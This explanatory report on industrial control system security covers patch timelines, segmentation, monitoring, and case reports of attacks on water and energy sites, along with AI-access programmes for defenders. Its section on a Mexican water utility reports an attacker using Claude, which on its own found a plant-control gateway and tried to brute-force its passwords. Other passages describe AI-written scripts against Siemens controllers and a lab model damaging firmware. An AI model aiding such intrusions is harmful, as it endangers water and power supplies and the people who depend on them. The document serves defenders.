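SANS has surveyed industrial security staff since 2017. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports answers from 330 people, more than half of them from organisations headquartered in the United States. Energy was the largest industry, with 20% of respondents. About 61% reported no vulnerability management for their controllers and the attached sensors and motors. Coverage was somewhat better in the office network and the zone between office and plant. An owner without a process for tracking controller flaws is unlikely to patch them promptly.

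An earlier SANS survey asked about patching more directly. Parsons's *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems* reports that 34% of teams install vendor-approved patches on a schedule that engineers have set and tested in advance. This figure shows how many teams follow such a schedule, not how often they patch, so a team that patches on schedule every two years would be included. The survey also found that 47% look for flaws by passively monitoring network traffic, but this result covers only finding flaws, not fixing them.

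The people who answer such surveys work in security, so organisations with no security staff hardly appear. Small water utilities are probably worse at patching than the averages suggest. The choice of respondents can also change the results greatly. In the SANS survey, 22% of organisations had suffered an incident in the previous year. TXOne Networks' *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), based on 200 senior executives, reports 60%. TXOne sells security products for plants and so has an interest in a high figure, but the executives surveyed may also have had larger companies in mind, or counted office incidents that the SANS respondents left out.

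In its 2025 survey, SANS asked organisations which attack scenarios they had planned for, and included AI-enabled attacks among the options. The most common answer, at 72%, was ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Only 14% felt fully prepared for future threats of any kind. In October 2026 SANS presented a separate survey, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), on which AI-enabled attacks security teams are seeing and whether their tools can detect them. Reports of AI-enabled attacks are hard to interpret because network records seldom show whether a person or a model chose the next command. In the 2025 survey, only 13% of respondents said they could follow an attack through all its stages.

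### From the patch to the next outage

None of these sources gives a complete timeline for one patch, so the one below uses assumed durations. The flaw is in a component of the pumping station's PLC that other brands also use. The component's maker publishes the flaw and a fix on day 0.

| Step | Assumed length in days | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| The PLC's maker builds the fix into its firmware | 60 | 60 |
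| The maker runs regression tests, to check that everything else still works | 45 | 105 |
| The utility tests the new firmware | 30 | 135 |
| The utility waits for its next yearly outage (average) | 182 | 317 |

The two vendor steps fit Nozomi Networks' description, in which each stage takes weeks and testing can take months. For tests such as the utility's, *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a paper on the European Union's NIS2 security rules, lists checks that the patch closes the flaw and does not conflict with operational, safety or legal limits, and a way to restore the old version if installation fails.

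The wait for the outage varies most. The utility can install the firmware 136 days after publication if the test ends the day before an outage, but must wait until about 499 days after publication if the test ends the day after one. If the flaw is in the maker's own code and stays secret until the firmware comes out, attackers have 105 fewer days to exploit it, and the average period of exposure is 212 days.

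Attackers are much faster. According to a Dragos figure cited in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the median time from the publication of a flaw to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025. At that speed, the controller with the secret flaw would remain unpatched for 188 days after the exploit appeared. The median can only cover flaws that get a public exploit, and some never do.

Nozomi Networks reports a far more alarming figure for software in general: on average, attackers now start using a flaw before its patch is public. A few flaws used long before their patches can pull the average below zero, even if most are not zero-days. For example, if attackers use three flaws 10 days after the patch and a fourth 50 days before it, the average is minus five days, but anyone who patched within 10 days would have been safe from three of the four.

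The same article describes tests of a restricted AI model on recently published flaws in Firefox and Windows. The model produced a first working demonstration in as little as 31 minutes, and exploits for 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows within hours. Each exploit cost about $2,000. A model can run and restart Firefox and Windows freely, whereas Forescout's WAGO exploit required a physical controller and an expert's help.

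If exploits for controllers did arrive after one day instead of 24, the controller's exposure after the exploit appears would rise by only 12%, from 188 days to 211, because it was already exposed for most of the year. The change matters much more for the remote-access gateway. If the utility patches the gateway 14 days after each release, it installs the patch ten days before a 24-day exploit would appear, but 13 days after a one-day exploit. Faster exploits therefore do the most damage to owners who used to patch in time.

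AI could also speed up the vendor's work. If the PLC vendor cut its two steps from 105 days to 15, the total would fall from 317 days to 227. A second outage each year would save about as much time by halving the average wait. If the utility can add a firewall rule within a week, and the rule stops the attack, the exposure would fall to seven days. Nozomi Networks proposes measuring the time until a plant has either installed the patch or confirmed that some other protection works, which would at least take such firewall rules into account.

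### Taking controllers off the internet

Disconnecting a controller has the strongest case of all the substitutes for patching. Forescout notes that attackers who could reach the controllers at the US water utilities could have produced all the reported effects without exploiting any flaw. New firmware would have left the controllers reachable. Disconnecting them closes that route, whether an attacker uses known flaws, zero-days or ordinary commands.

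The owner first has to know that the connection exists. Of Christopher's respondents, 31% had either no formal central list of remote-access points or no list at all. Outsiders who discover an exposed controller often can't warn its owner. Censys, in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), finds that about 70% of exposed industrial machines are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records name the telephone company instead of the utility.

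Most utilities still need remote access, and they usually move it to a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login. The VPN hides the controller from internet scans, but it also gives intruders another target. In 73% of all incidents Dragos has handled, intruders had obtained login details for a VPN or for a jump host, an intermediate computer that staff use to enter the plant network. TXOne's respondents traced 96% of OT incidents to a break-in on the office network, and taking a controller off the internet does not help once an intruder is there.

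### Segmentation

To fill the gap in vendors' advice, Huff and colleagues matched descriptions of 198 exploited flaws to known attack methods and then to defences, which gave 252 measures. Segmentation came up most often, partly because 74% of the flaws relevant to OT can be exploited without tricking anyone into clicking on something. Training staff does little against such attacks, but blocking a connection can stop them. The researchers rated the measures from written descriptions and did not test them on a network, so the ratings are expert opinion.

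In *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* (2026), SANS reports that attackers in real intrusions moved quickly from entry to damage where networks were poorly divided. Similar intrusions in well-divided networks were slower and easier to notice. SANS attributes the difference to network structure rather than to tools or staffing, but it gives no figures. Plants that divide their networks carefully may well be careful in other ways too, and only a comparison of otherwise similar plants could separate these effects.

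Most plants would have to improve their segmentation before they could rely on it. Dragos found poor segmentation in 81% of its assessments. Organisations that pay for an assessment are not a random sample, and their segmentation may be better or worse than average. In the SANS survey, 32% of respondents had introduced or significantly expanded segmentation in the past year. Segmentation also fails against an intruder with a valid login, because the firewall has to allow traffic from the jump host.

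### Filtering attacks in the network

Lee and Nozomi Networks both recommend virtual patching, which means protecting unpatched controllers with a firewall filter. Nozomi sells sensors for this purpose, and Lee's employer, Cisco, sells firewalls. Neither gives a figure for how many attacks such filters stop or how many harmless messages they block. In a plant, the second figure matters as much as the first, because a filter that drops a genuine command can stop a pump.

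Filtering also requires someone to know what the dangerous message looks like. A filter for one published flaw doesn't block attacks on unpublished ones, and an attacker may find a variant that gets past it. It also can't reject an ordinary stop command from the engineering workstation without blocking the engineers too. Limiting which machines may contact the controller prevents some of these attacks, so Lee recommends combining the two measures. He warns that even a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction, may fail because staff bypass it when it interferes with their work.

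Another approach is to correct the program while the controller keeps running. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a system that found flaws in control programs, usually in under a minute, and corrected them in memory. The correction delayed the program by about 17 microseconds at most, less than a hundredth of the three-millisecond limit for some electrical protection messages. One test used a laboratory model of a desalination plant. Operators would not have to wait for an outage to make the correction, but they would still want to test it first, and the method does not correct the firmware beneath the control program.

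### Monitoring

Monitoring can reveal an intruder before the damage is done, although it doesn't close the flaw. Estimates of how many plants have it vary widely, even within Dragos's material. *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (Help Net Security) cites Dragos's estimate that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring. Dragos's web page for the *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts it at 30%, and Dragos's assessments found adequate monitoring in 46% of cases. The 46% figure comes from paying customers, while the estimate of under 10% is meant to cover all OT networks. In the SANS survey, 49% of respondents had detection designed for industrial systems, but only 10% had full coverage at the level of the operators' screens.

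Monitoring equipment does not always raise an alarm. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, where testers attack a network with the owner's permission, the testers misused the system's own tools without triggering an alert. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled, the first sign was that staff noticed something in the plant behaving oddly.

Detection has become quicker among the organisations that SANS surveys. They detected 49% of incidents within a day, and contained about 65% within a day of detecting them. Detection at that speed would catch an intruder who spends weeks studying a plant, but it would be too slow to stop AI agents as fast as those in Booz Allen's laboratory. Against such agents, monitoring would mainly help the utility work out what happened and restore the right program.

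### Flaws that may never need a patch

Many industrial security specialists would object to treating every unpatched flaw as a failure. By Dragos's count, attackers were using only 4% of the flaws, and 27% needed no action. Parsons argues that severity scores alone are a poor reason to accept the risks of patching. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) makes the same argument. EmberOT sells monitoring for industrial networks, but the argument is sound for a controller that executes any command it receives.

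Nozomi Networks replies that infrequent patching was defensible only while plants were disconnected and exploits took weeks to write. How well this argument holds depends on why a plant is waiting to patch. If the controller already accepts any command, making exploits easier to write changes little. If attackers can't reach the device, an exploit for it is useless until they also get through the outer layers of defense. But if the only reason is that the flaw is hard to exploit, that reason weakens as exploits become easier to write. Dragos's published shares don't show how many flaws are in the "Next" or "Never" groups only because they are hard to exploit.

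For a plant with 1,000 flaws, Dragos's figures would put 30 in the "Now" group and 710 in "Next". If exploits became easier to write and one in ten of the 710 became urgent as a result, the number of urgent flaws would more than triple, from 30 to 101. The change would probably come first in gateways and workstations, for which AI models already write exploits quickly. For PLCs, Forescout's trouble with the WAGO controller suggests that "hard to exploit" was still a fair reason to delay a patch in 2026, though a plant that relies on it should check it again every few months.

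The "Now" group may already be too small. If the 4% of flaws in use by attackers and the 3% that needed immediate action come from the same set, Dragos judged that some flaws could wait even though attackers were using them. That can be reasonable when a plant can block the attack another way. In rating a flaw "Next", Dragos assumes that the plant can either wait safely or use another protection, but it found that segmentation, the most common protection, was poor in four out of five of its assessments.

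## Case reports of attacks on industrial systems

Most attackers who have disrupted power, heat or water supplies used stolen or default passwords, the plant's own software, or controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, rather than a newly discovered flaw. Investigators have confirmed that AI had a substantial role in two cases, both from 2026, and have reported no effect on machinery in either.

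### Attacks before 2025

Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers found in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It used four zero-days in Windows to spread and to take over the engineers' computers. From there it loaded altered programs into Siemens controllers, using the same functions engineers use. Operators saw normal readings while the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds, and the plant probably lost about 1,000 of them.

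In December 2015, attackers used stolen logins to take over the operators' screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened the breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, a program that sent ordinary commands in the grid's protocols cut part of Kyiv's supply for about an hour. The program included a tool to exploit a known flaw in Siemens protection relays, but the tool seems to have had no effect. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, attributes the attacks on Ukraine's grid to Russia.

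In 2017, attackers who had entered a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted its separate safety system. They used a zero-day in the safety controllers' firmware to install a hidden program known as TRITON. Staff had also left a key switch on the controllers in the position that allows changes. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

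In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking controllers in the US made by the Israeli company Unitronics. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) says the devices were on the public internet with default passwords. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the screens showed anti-Israel messages, and Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* adds that the attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line. The default password got its own CVE entry 16 days after that attack, so someone classifying the case now could count it as a known flaw even though it was uncatalogued at the time.

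In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Attackers had used FrostyGoop, the program that Wylie later tried to recreate, to send false commands to heating controllers over Modbus, a protocol that has no login. They may have entered the network through a flaw in a router, but investigators could not identify the flaw.

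### Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. According to CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, the farms had internet-facing firewalls that let staff log in remotely with only a password. Some of these firewalls had been vulnerable to known flaws in the past. Many devices behind the firewalls still had default passwords.

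The attackers damaged the firmware of some controllers, as Claude did by accident in Forescout's laboratory. The grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program designed to erase files, and customers kept their heating. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of the file-erasing program used at the manufacturing company.

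Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group that Western governments connect with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET instead named Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit behind the attacks on Ukraine's grid, and Dragos named a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Neither company was certain. All three attributions point to the Russian state. For Sandworm, the attack would continue ten years of attacks on power grids, but for the FSB group, which was known for spying, it would be the first publicly documented destructive attack.

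### Controllers in US water and energy sites

Soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, attackers began changing programs in US industrial controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other US bodies, says the disruption began no later than March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed controllers, first those made by Rockwell and later those made by Schneider Electric and Siemens.

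At one site the attackers loaded a program that kept the equipment working but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Investigators also found changes that had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so that a system could become dangerous without the operators noticing. A few victims had disruption and financial losses. This tampering is more serious than the slogans of 2023. The agencies were still finding the 2023 attackers' code on Unitronics controllers in 2026.

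Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program. The FBI and its partners advise owners to set it to the blocking position after checking that the correct program is loaded. At the pumping station, this would take one visit and no patch, but an engineer would then have to return for every change to the program.

Sources differ on whether the attackers used a flaw. The FBI and its partners describe opportunistic targeting and write that they are not highlighting a new vulnerability. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* reports that in March CISA added a 2021 flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers to its list of exploited flaws, after confirmed use by Iran-affiliated attackers. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login check, and Rockwell has no patch for it. Tenable sells tools for finding flaws, but its account is compatible with the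 FBI's because the flaw is five years old.

*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, links a longer campaign in the United States and Britain to the group behind the Unitronics attacks. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group spent about 18 months setting up more than 65 rented servers. It equipped them with genuine engineering software so that its traffic resembled an engineer's normal work, and used neither malware nor a zero-day. The state-linked group therefore seems to have put its effort into reaching more brands of controller, though it may also have had new flaws that it saw no reason to use.

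### The July wave

The attacks of late July were cruder and much easier to notice. The intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of older Rockwell controllers, which locked out the owners. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), written with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists loss of pressure and flooding among the results. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices and run their equipment by hand for a long time, according to CISA (2026).

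In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, an operator arrived on a Monday morning to find that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, the attackers compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The city disconnected them from the mobile network and worked by hand until it had dealt with the break-in. The tank on the hill in the pumping-station example would protect its town in the same way, as long as the water lasted and staff knew how to run the pumps themselves.

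The known extent of the attacks kept growing. On 30 July the FBI and the EPA counted at least seven affected states, and CBS News later reported a higher count in *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, reported more than 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone. CISA, quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, reported more than 100 exposed systems across the sector in July, commonly controllers wired directly to a mobile modem. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall another case in which so many targets had their operations affected at once.

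The attacks may have reached this scale partly because contractors install the same equipment in the same way for many customers. The FBI and the EPA note that similar network setups at several victims could let attackers repeat a success. An insecure setup that a contractor repeats can expose as many towns as a flaw in a shared component, but it has no CVE entry or patch, and a tool that searches code would not find it.

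The FBI had also warned the utilities about Iranian attackers in an advisory first published on 7 April, 110 days before the July wave began. The remedy needed no new firmware. The update of 22 July named two other families of Rockwell controllers, so an owner who only compared model numbers could have concluded that the advice did not apply, although the update also warned that every exposed controller might be at risk. CISA adds that some of the modems were undocumented, so the utilities that had them may not have known there was anything to disconnect.

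The US government had not officially named a culprit when McLaughlin wrote in August. US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, though not definitively, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump doubted this and blamed Minnesota's government, according to Schneier (2026) in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*. None of the groups McLaughlin asked about had claimed responsibility. Attackers who disable alarms want to stay hidden, while attackers who change passwords expect the owner to notice within hours, but one group can use both methods, so the difference does not show that different groups were responsible.

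The attackers' aim is also uncertain. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* cites a Minnesota police memo that says they were trying to contaminate drinking water by lowering the pressure in the pipes, which can let untreated groundwater seep in. But stopping a pump for long enough always lowers the pressure, so the drop alone does not prove that they intended contamination. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, summarizing NBC's reporting, says there was no evidence that the water had become unsafe.

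### The gateway at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's working material and asked Dragos to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

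The attacker used commercial AI models: Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and correct the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and produce summaries in Spanish. Claude's main script ran to 17,000 lines in 49 parts, all based on publicly known techniques. Cybersecurity Dive reports Gambit's finding that the attacker had compromised several of the victims by hand.

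The break-in at the utility began in its office network in January. The attacker, who had shown no interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey that network. Without being told to look for industrial systems, Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office and had a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. It identified the server as a valuable target that offered a route towards the plant and was protected by a single password. It then read the vendor's manuals, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the control network.

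A thief looking for data came close to a water system's controls because an AI model identified them. Many criminals who break into a utility's office network would previously have passed over such a server because they wouldn't have known what it was. Dragos thinks an intruder working by hand would have taken considerably longer than the few hours Claude needed. This expert estimate isn't based on a measured comparison, but AI clearly supplied knowledge that this attacker had not shown.

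Dragos, which sells network monitoring, concluded that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants also need to monitor their networks. In this case prevention worked because the password kept the attacker out, but the conclusion may still be right for the next utility attacked, whose password may be weaker. Dragos also played down the wider alarm, reporting that it had seen no attacker use AI to disrupt a plant autonomously and that the models had contributed no new industrial technique.

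### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare for attacks on Siemens controllers. The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA. It covers five product families, from old models to current ones, including versions that run safety functions. The main targets were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

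The attackers found exposed controllers through commercial services that scan the internet. They then had AI models write scripts from public information about the controllers and their known flaws. Some scripts used known flaws, and others got in through default or weak passwords. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software, partly by building them on a public programming library that engineers also use. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program.

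The agencies judged that the attackers were probably testing their tools on particular models and studying the sites so that they could cause disruption later. The attackers had both read data from controllers and written data to them. The agencies name no attacker or victim, and they describe physical damage only as a possibility. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

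Siemens gave a calmer account in TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026), saying it had seen no increase in attacks and no previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. An information-sharing group for the food industry had not heard of specific attacks from its members either. Siemens has a commercial reason to be reassuring, and the agencies want owners to act quickly. Both accounts could be accurate, because a utility with no network monitoring would not notice someone reading its controller's memory and would have nothing to report to Siemens.

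The agencies also claim, without offering measurements, that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write working scripts for attacks on industrial systems. Forescout's difficulties in the laboratory are only weak evidence against the claim, because a script that logs in with a default password and reads some values is much easier to write than the exploit Forescout wanted.

### How often attackers used a new flaw

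The table gives the answers for each case. "None reported" means that investigators have not published any evidence of a flaw or of AI.

| Attack | Flaw used | AI involved | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | New, in Windows | No | Damaged centrifuges |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | None reported | No | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Known, apparently without effect | No | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
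| TRITON, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | New, in safety controllers | No | Safe shutdown of the plant |
| Unitronics controllers, US, 2023 | Default passwords, catalogued as a flaw afterwards | None reported | Defaced screens; one pump reportedly stopped |
| FrostyGoop, Ukraine, 2024 | None reported in the controllers; possibly one in a router | None reported | More than 600 buildings without heating |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Mostly weak or default logins; possibly known flaws | Possibly, in a file-erasing program | Disabled controllers; power and heat continued |
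| Mexican water utility, 2026 | None reported against the gateway | Yes | None |
| US controllers, from March 2026 | One known flaw without a patch; otherwise none reported | None reported | Disabled alarms and shutdowns; some disruption |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | Stopped pumps, loss of pressure, flooding |
| Siemens controllers, US, August 2026 | Known | Yes | None reported |

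Attackers used new flaws in two of the 11 cases, most recently in 2017. The outages that affected the most people, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2024, came from ordinary commands. Udinmwen (2026) similarly observes in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that attackers are not using complicated flaws against US water systems, even though nearly half of the flaws found in their equipment have no patch.

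These cases support the argument that exposure matters more to industry than tools for finding flaws. Attackers usually choose the easiest method that works, and a default password takes almost no effort to try, unlike an exploit such as Forescout's. A utility with limited time should therefore look for forgotten modems before it reads about new flaws.

That advice is sound for a utility with exposed controllers. Once the owner has disconnected them, a new flaw in the gateway or firewall becomes worth buying for an attacker. In the Mexican case, for example, the password kept the attacker out, so getting in would have required a stolen login or a flaw in the gateway's software. Tools that search for flaws are likely to matter most at plants that have already fixed the easy problems.

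### Attacks that nobody noticed

The count also covers only attacks that somebody detected, investigated and described in public. An operator who can't log in to a controller calls for help the same day, but the owner may never notice a careful intruder who uses a zero-day. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but invented ones can show the possible effect. If investigators detected half of the attacks that use passwords or known flaws, and one in ten of those that use new flaws, the nine cases of the first kind would represent 18 attacks and the two of the second kind 20, so new flaws would play a part in more than half of all attacks.

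Quiet intrusions may be common. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China. McLaughlin describes it as hiding in US infrastructure in case of a conflict. Physical effects are harder to hide, but staff can mistake them for ordinary faults. Braham's operator first saw only a broken pump, and the engineers at Natanz replaced centrifuges without knowing about Stuxnet.

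Much information is missing even about detected attacks. SecureWorld names four affected Minnesota communities, but the state keeps the other 26 or more confidential, so outsiders can't check whether those utilities had old firmware, default passwords or something else in common. Old controllers also keep few records, so investigators may miss an exploit even when they look for one. The cases show that simple methods are enough to stop pumps and cut power, but not what share of all attacks use new flaws or how many attacks a defence has prevented.

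### Plants with separate safety systems

The TRITON attack suggests that previously unknown flaws matter more when the attacker wants to cause an explosion or a release of chemicals. Such an attacker also has to defeat the separate safety system, and the attackers in the Saudi case used a zero-day to do so. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, it could remove one of the main obstacles to the worst kind of attack.

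This matters less for a small waterworks, which may keep its alarms and shutdown functions in the same controller as the pump program. The 2026 attackers disabled such functions with ordinary engineering software. Even at the Saudi plant, staff might have stopped the attack by turning the key switch to its other position. The rarity of new flaws in the table is therefore more reassuring for water utilities, despite their other problems, than for refineries and chemical plants.

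### Known flaws in less skilled hands

AI models that can find new flaws can also help attackers turn a published advisory into a script that exploits a known one. The August advisory describes attackers doing this with older flaws. If AI continues to make such scripts easier to write, more people will be able to exploit each published flaw in an unpatched controller.

The two AI cases are limited evidence of how far attackers' use of AI against industrial systems has gone. One attack was stopped by a password, and the other had caused no reported damage when the agencies described it. The July attackers did more harm than either, apparently without AI. But both AI cases involved knowing what the equipment is and how to communicate with it. Most criminals used to stay away from plants because they lacked this knowledge, some of which a model can now supply. Without it, an attacker can make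 little use of the more than 100,000 flaws newly recorded in a year.

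## Programmes and laws meant to give defenders a lead

Since April 2026, AI companies and governments have tried to put defenders ahead of attackers by giving defenders early or subsidised access to strong AI models, changing the deadlines for disclosing flaws, and opening new channels for reporting them. A European Union law also requires manufacturers to fix security flaws in the connected products they sell. Most of these measures suit ordinary software better than industrial controllers that get new firmware once a year.

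### Access to restricted models

Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that the makers of important software could fix it before anyone else had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The roughly 50 organisations that had access in April were mainly large technology and finance companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reports that industrial companies and their trade groups pressed for access in the following weeks. It cites four anonymous people who knew of the private discussions, one of whom said that whoever chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms".

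The complaint is more convincing from manufacturers than from utilities. A water company can use a model to check its own scripts and settings, but it does not have the source code of the controllers it buys. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies with access would still have to decide what to patch first.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies and hardware makers. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours a company with widely used products over a town's water utility. This is reasonable as long as the company's fixes reach the town.

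Dragos joined Project Glasswing in June, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026), and Nozomi Networks followed in July. *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willing, 2026) reports that Moreno Carullo, Nozomi's technology chief, approved of finding flaws before attackers do but wrote that industrial systems were "missing from the picture". Nozomi's membership only partly fills that gap, because neither Nozomi nor Dragos makes controllers.

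In October Anthropic started a programme for operational technology with 11 founding partners. Rockwell Automation and Hitachi make industrial equipment. CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi and Palo Alto Networks sell security products or services, and Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte and PwC are consultancies. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplies models, on-site engineers and research on attackers, and the partners find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. The programme works more directly with industrial sites, such as pumping stations, than Glasswing did, and Rockwell can search the firmware of the controllers that attackers interfered with in 2026. But Sabin notes that nobody has explained how the partners will test and install fixes without interrupting service, or who will pay for the computing.

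Small towns are unlikely to be clients of the large consultancies, but they may have a better chance of getting help through governments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, reports that a separate programme, begun in June, has given models and technical support to more than half of US states. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that includes subsidised access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Even with cheaper access, small towns still have no one to check what the model finds.

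When it announced the October programme, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported open-source flaws by November. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company as also conceding that infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix. Anthropic described the small group of partners as a first step towards learning which methods are practical.

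### How quickly other models caught up

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its imitation company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

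Anthropic had lost nearly all of its lead over OpenAI, and Axios took this to mean that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected. But attackers gained little at first, because OpenAI also strictly limited its public models and gave less restricted ones only to defenders it had vetted. In June Anthropic still expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

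The limits loosened in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. At the start of that month, Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for such a release. According to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain cybersecurity requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Any safeguard of this kind relies on a guess about the user's intent, because a manufacturer and an attacker can ask for exactly the same search.

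Governments can also take access away. In June, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Willing writes that the government lifted the controls on models of this class at the end of the month. A manufacturer that plans its repairs around one company's model risks losing access before finishing them.

A model that people can run on their own computers, without any company's screening, ends the defenders' lead more completely. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model of this kind, entered Booz Allen's 28 October index in seventh place, with an attack score not far below that of the best US model. US models were still clearly better at finding flaws, so attackers seem to have gained a fairly strong tool for moving through networks before one for discovering zero-days.

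The best Chinese attack score has risen sharply since September, but Booz Allen has added 12 models to the index since then, so the rise does not measure how fast any one model improved. The index also does not go back to April, so it is hard to say whether GLM-5.3-Flash matches what Mythos Preview could do then.

### Whether 200 days is enough

The October index came about 200 days after early April, slightly longer than the 24-week head start that worked best in Landolt and colleagues' model. If the maker of the pumping station's PLC had access from the start and found a serious flaw on the first day, then with the durations assumed earlier, it would release new firmware on day 105 and the utility would finish testing it on day 135. If plants' yearly outages were spread evenly, about 18% of plants would have one between day 135 and day 200.

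A manufacturer that joined on 2 June had 148 days, which would have been enough for about 4% of plants. One that joined in October had 20 days, which was too little time to finish the firmware. Nobody finds every flaw in a product on the first day, so these figures overstate the programme's benefit.

The remote-access gateway can be patched much sooner. If its maker also needs 105 days and the utility installs the patch 14 days later, the gateway is patched on day 119, within both the April and June leads. This is a good argument for a short lead, which also helps with products that have not yet shipped.

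Security companies can also use the time to prepare filters, known as virtual patches. After using AI to find more than 14,000 unknown flaws in open-source software, Palo Alto Networks (2026) started a programme to coordinate these patches with makers of industrial and medical systems, among others. If a patch reaches the utility's firewall before the flaw becomes public, the controller has some protection from the first day. Palo Alto Networks sells the firewalls. An attacker who owns one can study what it has started to block.

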